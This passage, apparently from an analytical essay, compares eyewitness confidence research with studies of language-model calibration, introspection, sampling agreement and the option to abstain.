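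The rule about testing memory only once applies less strictly to models. A witness cannot forget the first lineup, but a developer can ask a model the same question in a new conversation, without the earlier answer or the user's reaction. A second test in the same conversation is still influenced by the first, but Gemma's good calibration when its answer was hidden suggests that a test in a new conversation can avoid this.

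A saved confidence rating may also help a model resist pressure. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) compared several ways of protecting Llama 3.1 8B from persuasive users. Giving the model its earlier confidence rating worked better than instructing it to be careful about user feedback. A method called ConfChat, which uses calibrated confidence directly in generating each reply, worked better still, although it raised first-turn accuracy by only 1.3% on average. Similarly, Wells and Bradfield found that witnesses were less influenced by praise when they had first considered how sure they were.

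## The view that a language model is too unlike a witness for the lessons to apply

The fourth view is that people and language models differ too much for findings about one to count as evidence about the other. A witness who has been praised and a model that has been challenged can both end up with confidence that doesn't match the evidence, but the causes may differ. A sceptic can also point out that a model draws on many texts rather than one event, that its statements of confidence may not describe anything inside it, that people can ask it the same question many times, and that most questions it gets come without a list of candidates.

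### One event or many texts

A witness tries to recognise a face seen once, perhaps for a few seconds in bad light, whereas a model asked for the capital of Peru draws on what it learned from thousands of passages. Psychologists make a similar distinction in human memory between remembering an event and knowing a general fact, and have compared people's confidence in the two.

Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012), in *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, showed 53 psychology students a three-minute film of a bank robbery. The students then answered 40 general-knowledge questions, such as which family were the Capulets' enemies, and 40 questions about the film, such as what the robber was holding in his car. They had to answer every question and rate their confidence from 0 to 100%, using 0 for a pure guess.

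After the researchers dropped two very easy general-knowledge questions, students got 46% of the general-knowledge questions and 43% of the film questions right. Their average confidence almost matched their accuracy for general knowledge, at 47%, but was ten points too high for the film, at 53%. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better for general knowledge. When a student rated a right and a wrong answer differently, the right one had the higher rating about nine times in ten for general knowledge and eight in ten for the film.

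The students were about equally confident in their right answers in both parts. The difference came from their wrong answers about the film, in which they were too confident. Luna and Martín-Luengo suggest that people fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens in a bank robbery, and that these details seem right because they are typical. The general-knowledge questions always came first, so the longer wait before the film questions may have contributed to the difference.

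Most questions that people ask a model are more like general-knowledge questions than questions about a witnessed event. This is encouraging, because human confidence was more informative on general knowledge. But some of a model's errors resemble the students' errors about the film. A model that invents a birthday for a little-known chemist also fills a gap with something typical, and a fact that appeared once in the training text is more like a detail glimpsed once than a widely known fact such as the capital of Peru.

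### Whether stated confidence describes anything inside the model

A model's training text contains many phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", so a model could learn to produce them in the right places without using any estimate of its own accuracy. A sceptic can therefore argue that a witness reports a feeling of certainty, while a model only imitates such reports.

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) altered the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, of Claude models. To inject the idea of capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted the activations for a comparison text from those for a text in capitals, then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed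 and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly available Claude models never reported an injected thought. Lindsey nevertheless called the ability "highly unreliable".

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences about moral and immoral acts, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations for that sentence. After enough examples, the model could often predict the label for a new sentence, which they took as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

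In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined both kinds of evidence. They argue that a test of introspection must require information that the input does not contain. The labels in the sentence task failed this requirement, because a simple classifier given only the words predicted many of them as well as the model did. When the researchers chose a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' moral content, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

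Singh and his co-authors tested whether models were detecting injected thoughts, which are not part of the input, or only noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported injections in many of these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the injected concept.

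Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection in models is insufficient, which leaves open whether models can introspect. They also note that people often invent explanations for their own behavior and judge their memory by shallow cues such as familiarity. Wells and Bradfield's witnesses did something similar when they inferred from an officer's praise how certain they must have been. A witness's confidence is therefore not a direct reading of memory either, but courts can still use it if it predicts accuracy.

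The source of a model's confidence rating is more relevant to honest abstention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model was given a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions for rating its confidence. It then wrote the rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot reflect the instructions that follow. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, altering those activations should have had little effect on the rating.

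The researchers could raise or lower the model's confidence rating by altering the activations at the line break, but not by altering those one token later. Replacing the line-break activations with those from a question on which the model had low confidence lowered a high rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the model from attending to the question and answer as it wrote the rating had no more effect than a control. The model had apparently formed an estimate of its confidence as it finished the answer, then retrieved it when asked. Most of the witnesses Wells and Bradfield described, by contrast, seem not to assess their certainty until someone asks.

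The rating also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the rating predicted accuracy less well than the answer's average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give the sceptic more support. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they looked for one pattern of activations that predicted how often the model would get a question right and another that predicted the confidence it would state. They found both, but the two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The activations contained a usable estimate of the model's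 accuracy, but the stated confidence largely didn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar measured activations before the model wrote an answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found the estimate just after the answer, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

The problem became worse when a model had to answer a question and rate its confidence in the same reply, because the patterns for confidence and accuracy pointed in nearly opposite directions. If the same happens in stronger models, it is a reason to doubt that models should give the rating with the answer, even though that is the obvious counterpart of recording a witness's confidence immediately. Miao and Ungar instead obtained the rating in a separate run and adjusted it to match the internal estimate, which reduced calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its earlier level.

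Training can also make a model's reports of its own knowledge more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked small models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and gave each copy a point for a right answer and a point for a yes or no that matched whether it had answered correctly. They then adjusted the model towards the copies that scored best.

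They measured self-knowledge as the distance between the bell curves for right and wrong answers, which was 1.5 in the signal detection example. Training raised this distance from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B. Without this training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68, although all three answered far more questions correctly than Qwen. Gemini said it knew the answer to 96% of the questions and got 93% right, so its reports were usually correct. But it also correctly answered 77% of the questions it said it could not answer.

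The models might have learned only which questions look familiar. To check, Park and colleagues taught another small model facts about invented events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge whether it knew an answer. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it had never been trained to judge whether it knew them. This is good evidence that the model's reports can depend on what it has learned and not just on how familiar a question looks, whether or not we call that introspection. It doesn't show whether rewarding such reports keeps them truthful.

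### Asking the same question many times

Unlike a witness, a model can answer the same question in ten new conversations without one answer affecting the next. If most of the answers agree, the developer can use the level of agreement as a measure of confidence, without asking the model how sure it is.

If the model has at most a 10% chance of giving any particular date for the chemist's birthday, ten samples will almost certainly disagree. The disagreement reveals the model's uncertainty even when a company withholds the token probabilities. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer do not count as disagreement.

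But if the model has learned a wrong date and gives it 98% of the time, all ten samples will show that date in 82% of tests. Taking more samples would measure more precisely how often the model gives each date, but would add no information about the chemist. The same would be true of repeated lineups if police could reset a witness's memory after each one. A witness who was guessing would pick different people, while one who had mistaken an innocent lookalike for the culprit would pick the lookalike every time.

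Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from varying errors very well, with an AUROC of 0.88 on science questions and 0.92 on trivia. For repeated errors, the figures were 0.46 and 0.52, about the same as chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

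Estimates of how often models repeat an error depend on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of errors persisted across ten samples. Among answers that the models gave at least 95% probability, agreement between samples detected errors barely better than chance.

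Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without written reasoning, so that nothing else about the model changed. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers matched rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. But the share of problems on which a model got fewer than half its samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors, but made agreement between answers a poorer way to catch them. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.4% on an American law school admissions test whether the researchers counted its first answer or the most common of five.

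A model can answer hard questions consistently and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a university course. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries from a graduate-level science test, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller model from the same family was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

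Asking a different model can help, much as a second witness who stood elsewhere adds more than a second interview with the first. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combined agreement within a model with agreement between models, which improved decisions about when to abstain. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so agreement between different companies' models is not fully independent evidence.

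Repeated sampling thus gives developers a tool that police don't have. Disagreement among the samples is a strong reason to hedge or abstain, though agreement is a weaker reason to trust an answer.

### Short lists and open questions

A witness can choose from a lineup of perhaps six faces by comparing them with one another. This relative judgement is one of the main explanations for mistaken identifications. The sceptic can argue that it has no equivalent when someone asks a model for the date of an event, because the question usually doesn't include candidate answers.

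Unlike a lineup, an open question supplies no candidates, but this difference is smaller than it looks because a model always has candidates of its own. If the question asks for a date, some date will be the most probable even when none is well supported. A more important difference is that open questions have no fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. Blind guesses at open questions are rarely right, so lucky guesses make up a smaller share of the right answers than in a lineup. But a witness who picks a filler is known to be wrong, and nothing similar exposes a model's wrong guesses.

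Open questions may make confidence more informative. Luna and Martín-Luengo cite two studies from the 1990s in which confidence matched accuracy better when people recalled an answer than when they recognised it. One explanation is that producing an answer gives people more clues to its quality, such as how quickly it came to mind.

The evidence from language models is thin. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, using multiple-choice and short-answer versions of the same two sets of questions. The models' choices were only weakly related to whether they had earlier answered a question correctly. The strength of this relation did not differ significantly between the formats, but the result was close enough to the usual cutoff (p = 0.08) that a real difference remains possible.

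In Ding's data, agreement predicted correctness better on mathematics problems with 1,000 possible answers than on science questions with four options. The subjects differed too, so the answer format may not explain the gap. But some of the agreement on the science questions came from the model's preference for certain positions in the list. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options. A developer who uses multiple-choice tests to check a model's confidence should therefore vary the order of the options and repeat the check on open questions before relying on it there.

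### Which lessons need a shared psychology

One way to sort the lessons is to ask whether they would also hold for a smoke alarm, which has only a sensor that gives an imperfect signal and a threshold at which it sounds. It has no memory and doesn't assess its own accuracy.

The lessons about the trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy, the right threshold for a given penalty, and the effect of a different mix of questions all pass this test. They follow from arithmetic, so they apply whether or not a model can introspect. To use them, a developer only has to measure how good the signal is.

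Other lessons depend on how people remember and how they respond to one another. Examples are the effects of praise, witnesses' reluctance to say "I don't know" unprompted, and the accuracy of highly confident suspect identifications, which depends on human memory for faces as well as the lineup procedure. For a model, such findings are hypotheses to test, and some already fit poorly. GPT-5-mini, for example, does abstain unprompted.

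The advice to record confidence before anyone reacts to the answer falls between the two groups. It applies as long as later remarks can change confidence without making it more accurate, and experiments on models have shown this directly. The reasons may differ from those in people.

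## Whether high confidence still means high accuracy when memory or knowledge is weak

Witnesses who see a culprit briefly, from far away or in bad light make more mistakes than those with a good view. Researchers disagree about whether their confidence falls enough to match. If it does, a witness who claims to be certain is as likely to be right after a bad view as after a good one, because few witnesses with a bad view will claim certainty. Otherwise, courts will hear confident mistakes in the cases where memory is weakest. A similar problem arises when a user asks a language model about a subject where its knowledge is weak.

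### How a witness with a weak memory could stay accurate

Wixted and Wells predicted that high-confidence identifications would remain accurate after a poor view, as long as police ran the lineup properly. Signal detection theory shows what witnesses would have to do for this to be true. Suppose police show a witness one photograph, which is of the culprit half the time. On average, the culprit's face matches the witness's memory better than an innocent person's does, by 2 standard deviations after a good view of the crime and by 1 after a poor view. The witness says "I'm certain it's him" when the match exceeds a threshold, which the table gives in standard deviations above the average match for an innocent face.

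| | Good view | Poor view, same threshold | Poor view, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for "I'm certain" | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Culprits identified with certainty | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| Innocent people identified with certainty | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Accuracy of certain identifications | 96% | 87% | 96% |

A witness who keeps the same threshold for certainty after a poor view becomes less accurate when certain. Raising the threshold restores the accuracy, but identifications made with certainty then become very rare. In 1998 Vincent Stretch and Wixted proposed the constant likelihood ratio model, in which people do raise the threshold. Under the rival optimality hypothesis, which Kenneth Deffenbacher proposed in 1980, confidence becomes a poorer guide to accuracy as conditions get worse.

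To adjust their confidence correctly, witnesses must know how much a bad view has weakened their memory, and they can be wrong about this. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which witnesses answered easy or difficult questions before they viewed a lineup. The questions changed what witnesses believed about their memory, but not how well they could tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

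### The dispute over viewing conditions

Some experiments support Wixted and Wells. In 2013 Matthew Palmer, Neil Brewer and colleagues showed people a face for 5 or 90 seconds. People made fewer correct identifications after the shorter view, but highly confident witnesses were very accurate in both conditions. In 2019, however, Palmer, Brewer and James Sauer warned that in real cases a very long delay or very dim light might affect confidence in ways researchers cannot predict.

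Moore and colleagues list other experiments that found lower accuracy among confident witnesses when people had seen the culprit from 12.5 or 20 metres away, waited ten minutes before the lineup or faced several difficulties at once. None of these conditions is extreme for a real crime.

The two sides also differ over how accurate a confident witness should be. Moore and colleagues count any accuracy below 95% as a failure of the prediction, a standard they take from Wixted and Wells's examples. In a 2021 study of children who had a good view, high-confidence identifications were 87% accurate at ages 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9 and 97% at ages 10 to 17. The researchers described all three figures as high, but the first two fall below Moore and colleagues' 95% standard.

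In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) object to what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. A court rarely knows how good a witness is at recognising faces.

They also reject the conclusion Wixted and others drew from Brandon Garrett's research, that the mistaken witnesses in the DNA exonerations were hesitant at first. Garrett, a co-author of the objection, had obtained records from 161 trials. He found some early sign of trouble in 91 of them, such as the witness picking a filler, but a witness testified to having been unsure at first in only 34. Police had recorded the entire identification procedure in just four cases, so nobody knows how many of the other witnesses were confident from the start.

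### Recent experiments on weak memories

Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, ran four experiments with a total of 456 students. In each of 36 or 40 rounds, students saw a picture of a man with an angry expression, did another task for a minute or two, and then tried to recognise him with a neutral expression in a single photograph or a lineup. In three experiments, the first picture appeared for either 1 or 5 seconds. In the fourth, it appeared for 1 second and was clear, blurry or grainy.

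Confidence helped predict accuracy in all four conditions. Averaged over the conditions, identifications of the suspect were 61% to 69% accurate at the lowest level of confidence and 93% to 96% accurate at the highest. Decision speed predicted accuracy less well, although identifications that were both fast and confident were the most accurate. Carlson and colleagues conclude that memory strength had little or no effect on the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

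But that relationship can remain strong while the most confident witnesses become less accurate. In the first experiment, identifications made with the highest confidence were 97% accurate when students had seen the face for 5 seconds and 92% accurate when they had seen it for 1 second.

The students also had advantages over real witnesses. They waited two minutes at most, and they saw both easy and difficult faces, so they could compare the two and adjust their confidence. They also knew a test was coming, but that may matter less. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* (Baldassari, Moore and colleagues, 2023) found that telling volunteers beforehand what to expect did not change how well their confidence predicted accuracy.

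To make the experience more realistic, Moore and colleagues had 1,055 participants, aged 5 to 35, watch a 360-degree film through virtual reality headsets. It showed two men stealing a woman's bags in a park, with the thieves in view for 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then viewed two six-person lineups, one for each thief, and rated their confidence from "very unsure" to "very sure". Only one of the lineups contained the real culprit.

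Their memories were poor after both versions of the film. Depending on their age and how long they had seen the thieves, participants identified the culprit in only 12% to 24% of the lineups that contained him. When children said they were very sure, their suspect identifications were about 56% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance. Children aged 5 to 8 said they were very sure after about a third of their decisions. Adults said so after only 15 of their 426 decisions. They picked someone in eight of those 15, and all eight picks were fillers.

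The results are strong evidence that young children can be very sure when their memories are poor. The adult results are harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues say the prediction failed for adults too, but eight picks are too few for a useful estimate of accuracy. Most adults avoided the top rating, as the constant likelihood ratio model predicts for people with weak memories. The experiment also cannot show how exposure time affects confidence, because the longer view did not significantly improve memory. Having two thieves, or a blurred picture in the headset, may have made the task hard for everyone.

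People usually recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, so cross-race identification is another test of weak memory. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, showed 202 White and 203 Asian participants four short films of a theft, two with a White thief and two with an Asian one. Participants then saw the members of each lineup one at a time. The Asian participants, most of whom lived in the United States, recognised both groups about equally well, but the White participants recognised White faces better. The table shows the likely range of accuracy for their suspect identifications.

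| Confidence of White participants | White culprits | Asian culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 76–83% | 58–69% |
| 51–70% | 80–89% | 55–68% |
| 71–90% | 88–93% | 80–90% |
| 91–100% | 95–99% | 82–93% |

At the highest level of confidence, White participants were less accurate with the Asian culprit, as the optimality hypothesis predicts. But the comparison includes only one Asian culprit, because Töredi and colleagues dropped the other after finding that his culprit-absent lineup was biased. By a standard measure of fairness, the two Asian culprit-absent lineups had the equivalent of 1.6 and 2.4 plausible faces, compared with 3.5 and 4.1 for the White ones, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the lineups rather than race. Overall measures of calibration also did not differ significantly by the culprit's race.

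The most likely explanation for these results is that adults with weak memories lower their confidence, but not always by enough. Their most confident identifications may then be about 90% accurate instead of 97%, which means about three times as many errors. Those identifications are still much better evidence than hesitant ones.

### How the share of guilty suspects changes the answer

Most of these experiments put the culprit in half the lineups, so their accuracy figures apply when half of all suspects are guilty. In real cases, the share of suspects who are guilty depends on how much evidence police have before they show a witness a lineup.

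Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, studied showups, the single-suspect procedure that police usually use soon after a crime. In their first experiment, at a science festival in Bristol, visitors looked at a stranger for ten seconds and, five minutes later, saw either the same person or someone else. All 72 visitors who said it was definitely the same person were right, but they had a good view and a short wait.

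The researchers then examined 153 police showups in Denver and Hartford. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so two former prosecutors rated the strength of the evidence in each case. Mickes and colleagues presumed suspects were guilty if the evidence was strong and innocent if it was weak, and left out 11 cases in between.

| Witness's response | Presumed guilty | Presumed innocent | Share presumed guilty |
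|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely the person | 72 | 7 | 91% |
| Probably the person | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Possibly the person | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Not the person | 4 | 13 | 24% |

Low confidence was a clear warning, but "definitely" was no better a sign of a correct identification than "probably". The prosecutors' ratings are an imperfect substitute for knowing whether an identification was correct. One of the six categories they rated was information about the identification, and a confident witness may also lead police to look harder for other evidence. Both would make confidence look like a better guide to accuracy than it was.

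The 91% figure also depends on how many of the suspects were guilty. Witnesses said "definitely" for 63% of the 115 suspects presumed guilty and 26% of the 27 presumed innocent, so they were 2.4 times as likely to say it for a guilty suspect. There were also 4.3 guilty suspects for every innocent one. Multiplying the two ratios gives about ten guilty suspects for each innocent one among the "definitely" responses, or 91% guilty. If police had presented equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, and witnesses had responded the same way, the ratio would have been 2.4 to 1, or 71% guilty.

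The next table repeats this calculation for other shares of guilty suspects. For comparison, it includes Wixted and Wells's illustration of a fair test, in which witnesses confidently identify 37% of culprits and 2% of innocent people.

| Share of suspects who are guilty | Accuracy of "definitely" in the police showups | High-confidence accuracy in Wixted and Wells's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (as in Denver and Hartford) | 91% | 99% |
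| 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 35% | 57% | 91% |
| 20% | 38% | 82% |

The showup figures are rough because they depend on only seven confident identifications of suspects who were presumed, not known, to be innocent. But they show that the share of guilty suspects matters most when confidence separates the guilty from the innocent poorly, as it may after a bad view. A bad view could also lower that share, because a witness who barely saw the culprit can give only a vague description, and police who rely on it may stop more innocent people.

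The same calculation applies to a language model, with right answers in place of guilty suspects. Suppose a model is 2.4 times as likely to attach "I'm sure" to a right answer as to a wrong one. Its "I'm sure" answers will be 91% accurate on a topic where it gets 80% of questions right, but 38% accurate on a topic where it gets 20% right.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Part of this effect can come from uncertainty about which questions are hard, rather than from a failure of judgement.

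In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones, but it can tell which kind it is facing only three times out of four. When a question seems easy, the model's chance of being right is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. When a question seems hard, the chance is 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated if it states these figures as its confidence.

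If a researcher separates the questions by their true difficulty, the model appears biased. It gets 90% of the easy questions right, although its average confidence on them is only 75% because it mistakes some of them for hard ones. On the hard questions, its average confidence is 65%, and it gets only 50% right. The model's confidence is as accurate as its imperfect estimates of difficulty allow. But if a user asks only hard questions, answers given at 80% confidence will still be right only half the time.

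This kind of noise cannot explain overconfidence across a whole test. In the example, average confidence equals average accuracy, at 70%. If a model is overconfident across a whole test, either its confidence is too high in general or the test is harder than the mix of questions it is calibrated for.

### LifeEval and other tests of models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Across the six sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from an American law school admissions test, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

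These subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American government life tables give the correct probability. Guessing within 20 years is usually easy, especially if the person is already 80, while guessing within one year is nearly always hard.

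When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was just under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models lowered their confidence for the harder task, but by much less than they should have.

The average does not show the large difference between models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and ordinary chat models. The last column below shows how fast overconfidence grew as difficulty increased. A value of 0 means confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and a value near 1 means confidence hardly fell.

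| Type of model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Correlation between the two | Growth of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Claude Haiku 3, one of the oldest models tested, had a value of 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same however hard the question was. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a value of only 0.05. On this test, the hard-easy effect was mostly a weakness of the chat models.

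Good calibration may be easier on LifeEval than elsewhere. Each question specifies how close the model's guess must be, which makes the difficulty explicit, and some models may have learned the life tables in training. The wording of a question about an obscure chemist doesn't indicate how hard it is, so the model has to detect that its own knowledge is weak.

Other research suggests that language models have trouble matching their confidence to their accuracy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues) found that the confidence of three earlier models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident. Most predicted success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally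 no better at it.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They recognised the very hardest problems as hard, but on the rest their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. When the researchers added misleading information, it did the most damage on the problems the models had rated as easy. A developer who checks only the answers to problems that a model rates as hard would miss many of these errors.

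### Confident errors caused by familiarity

Confidence can also be too high because a face or a name seems familiar. In 2025 Anthropic published research that traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches an answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines by default when it is asked about something unfamiliar. When a name is familiar, other internal signals suppress that default and the model answers.

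The researchers asked the model about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and it declined to answer. When they artificially activated the signals for a familiar name, it began to invent facts about him. Because they changed only the model's internal activity, this is good evidence that these signals help cause the answer.

The same failure can happen without any intervention. A review of the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, discusses the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough that a model doesn't decline to answer, so it guesses even when it lacks the fact the user wants, such as the title of one of his papers.

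Witnesses can make a comparable mistake when they recognise an innocent man in a lineup from a shop or an online photograph and conclude that he committed the crime. Psychologists call this unconscious transference. Carlson and colleagues list a familiar innocent suspect among the known cases where high confidence does not mean high accuracy. Berkowitz and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a shop clerk who is punched by a customer, sees another man's police photograph in a newspaper and then confidently identifies that man in a lineup. Even a perfectly run lineup would not prevent this error, because the clerk does recognise the face.

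In both cases the sense of familiarity is accurate, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. The witness has seen the man before, though not at the crime, and the model has read about the person, though not the fact it needs. In signal detection theory, this familiarity makes a wrong answer a stronger match, so the resulting mistakes can come with high confidence.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic's experiment tested whether a model answers at all, not how much confidence it states. The model also declined by default, whereas many witnesses feel they ought to choose someone. Still, the comparison suggests a test in which developers ask a model for little-known facts about both famous and obscure people. If familiarity causes confident errors, the model should make more of them about the famous people.

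### Reporting accuracy by difficulty and topic

An average over all conditions cannot show whether confident answers remain accurate when memory or knowledge is weak. Researchers need to report high-confidence accuracy separately for each viewing distance, delay, and combination of witness and suspect race in eyewitness studies, and for each topic and level of difficulty in tests of language models.

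These figures are also reliable only if they are based on enough confident answers. Moore and colleagues originally planned to collect 30 to 40 high-confidence identifications for each group. If 38 out of 40 were correct, the observed accuracy would be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. That range is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Witnesses with weaker memories also make fewer confident identifications, so the weak-memory conditions, which matter most here, need the most participants.

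Developers can collect thousands of confident answers from a model in a day. With 2,000 of them, the margin of error around an accuracy of 95% is about one percentage point. Defining difficulty fairly is harder. If developers call a question hard because the model got it wrong, the model will look overconfident on hard questions by definition. They need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the answers they are scoring, such as the life tables in LifeEval, the success rate of other models, or how often a fact appears in the training text.

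## Whether an option to abstain removes errors selectively or only reduces answering

Suppose a police force adds a "not sure" option to its lineups and one witness in five uses it. If those witnesses would mostly have picked an innocent person, the option prevents many mistaken identifications and few correct ones. If they would have been right as often as the other witnesses, it removes correct and mistaken identifications in the same proportion, so the ones that remain are no more reliable than before. The same two outcomes are possible when a developer lets a language model decline questions.

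In most real cases, an option to abstain removes errors somewhat selectively. People and models tend to abstain when their confidence is low, so if confidence is at all informative, they drop a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. But police who already record confidence could get the same result by giving little weight to low-confidence identifications. An option to abstain helps beyond this only if it improves discrimination, for example because witnesses know more about their memory before they choose than they can express in a rating afterwards.

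### Later tests of a "not sure" option

In Weber and Perfect's experiments, described in *The Jury Expert*, the option to abstain seemed to remove errors selectively, since mistaken identifications fell and correct ones did not. Other researchers have had less success. Steblay and Phillips (2010), in *The not‐sure response option in sequential lineup practice*, showed 378 people a filmed crime and then a six-person lineup, either all at once or one face at a time (sequentially). Some people could answer only yes or no, and others could also say "not sure". The option reduced choosing only in the sequential lineups, where both correct and mistaken identifications fell. Steblay and Phillips thought it had probably raised the witnesses' threshold for choosing someone.

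Steblay (2012), in *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*, nevertheless reported to the US Department of Justice that the option benefits accuracy. The sequential lineup with a "not sure" option had produced the highest diagnosticity ratio, the rate at which witnesses identify the culprit divided by the rate at which they identify an innocent suspect. But a higher threshold raises this ratio even if discrimination stays the same. In the earlier signal detection example, raising the threshold increases the ratio from 3.4 (77% to 23%) to 7.5 (50% to 6.7%) without moving the curves.

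Shaela Jalava, Andrew Smith and Simona Mackovichova tested a "not sure" option in showups, where the witness sees one person. In *Providing witnesses with an option to say 'I'm not sure'*, they gave 2,003 online workers and 721 students either a clear or a degraded view of a filmed crime. People with the degraded view said "not sure" more often, so they seem to have used the option sensibly. Those who had the option reported more confidence in the decisions they made, but they were no better at telling the culprit from an innocent person, and their identifications of the suspect were no more reliable. If this happens in real cases, courts will hear from somewhat more confident witnesses who are no more likely to be right.

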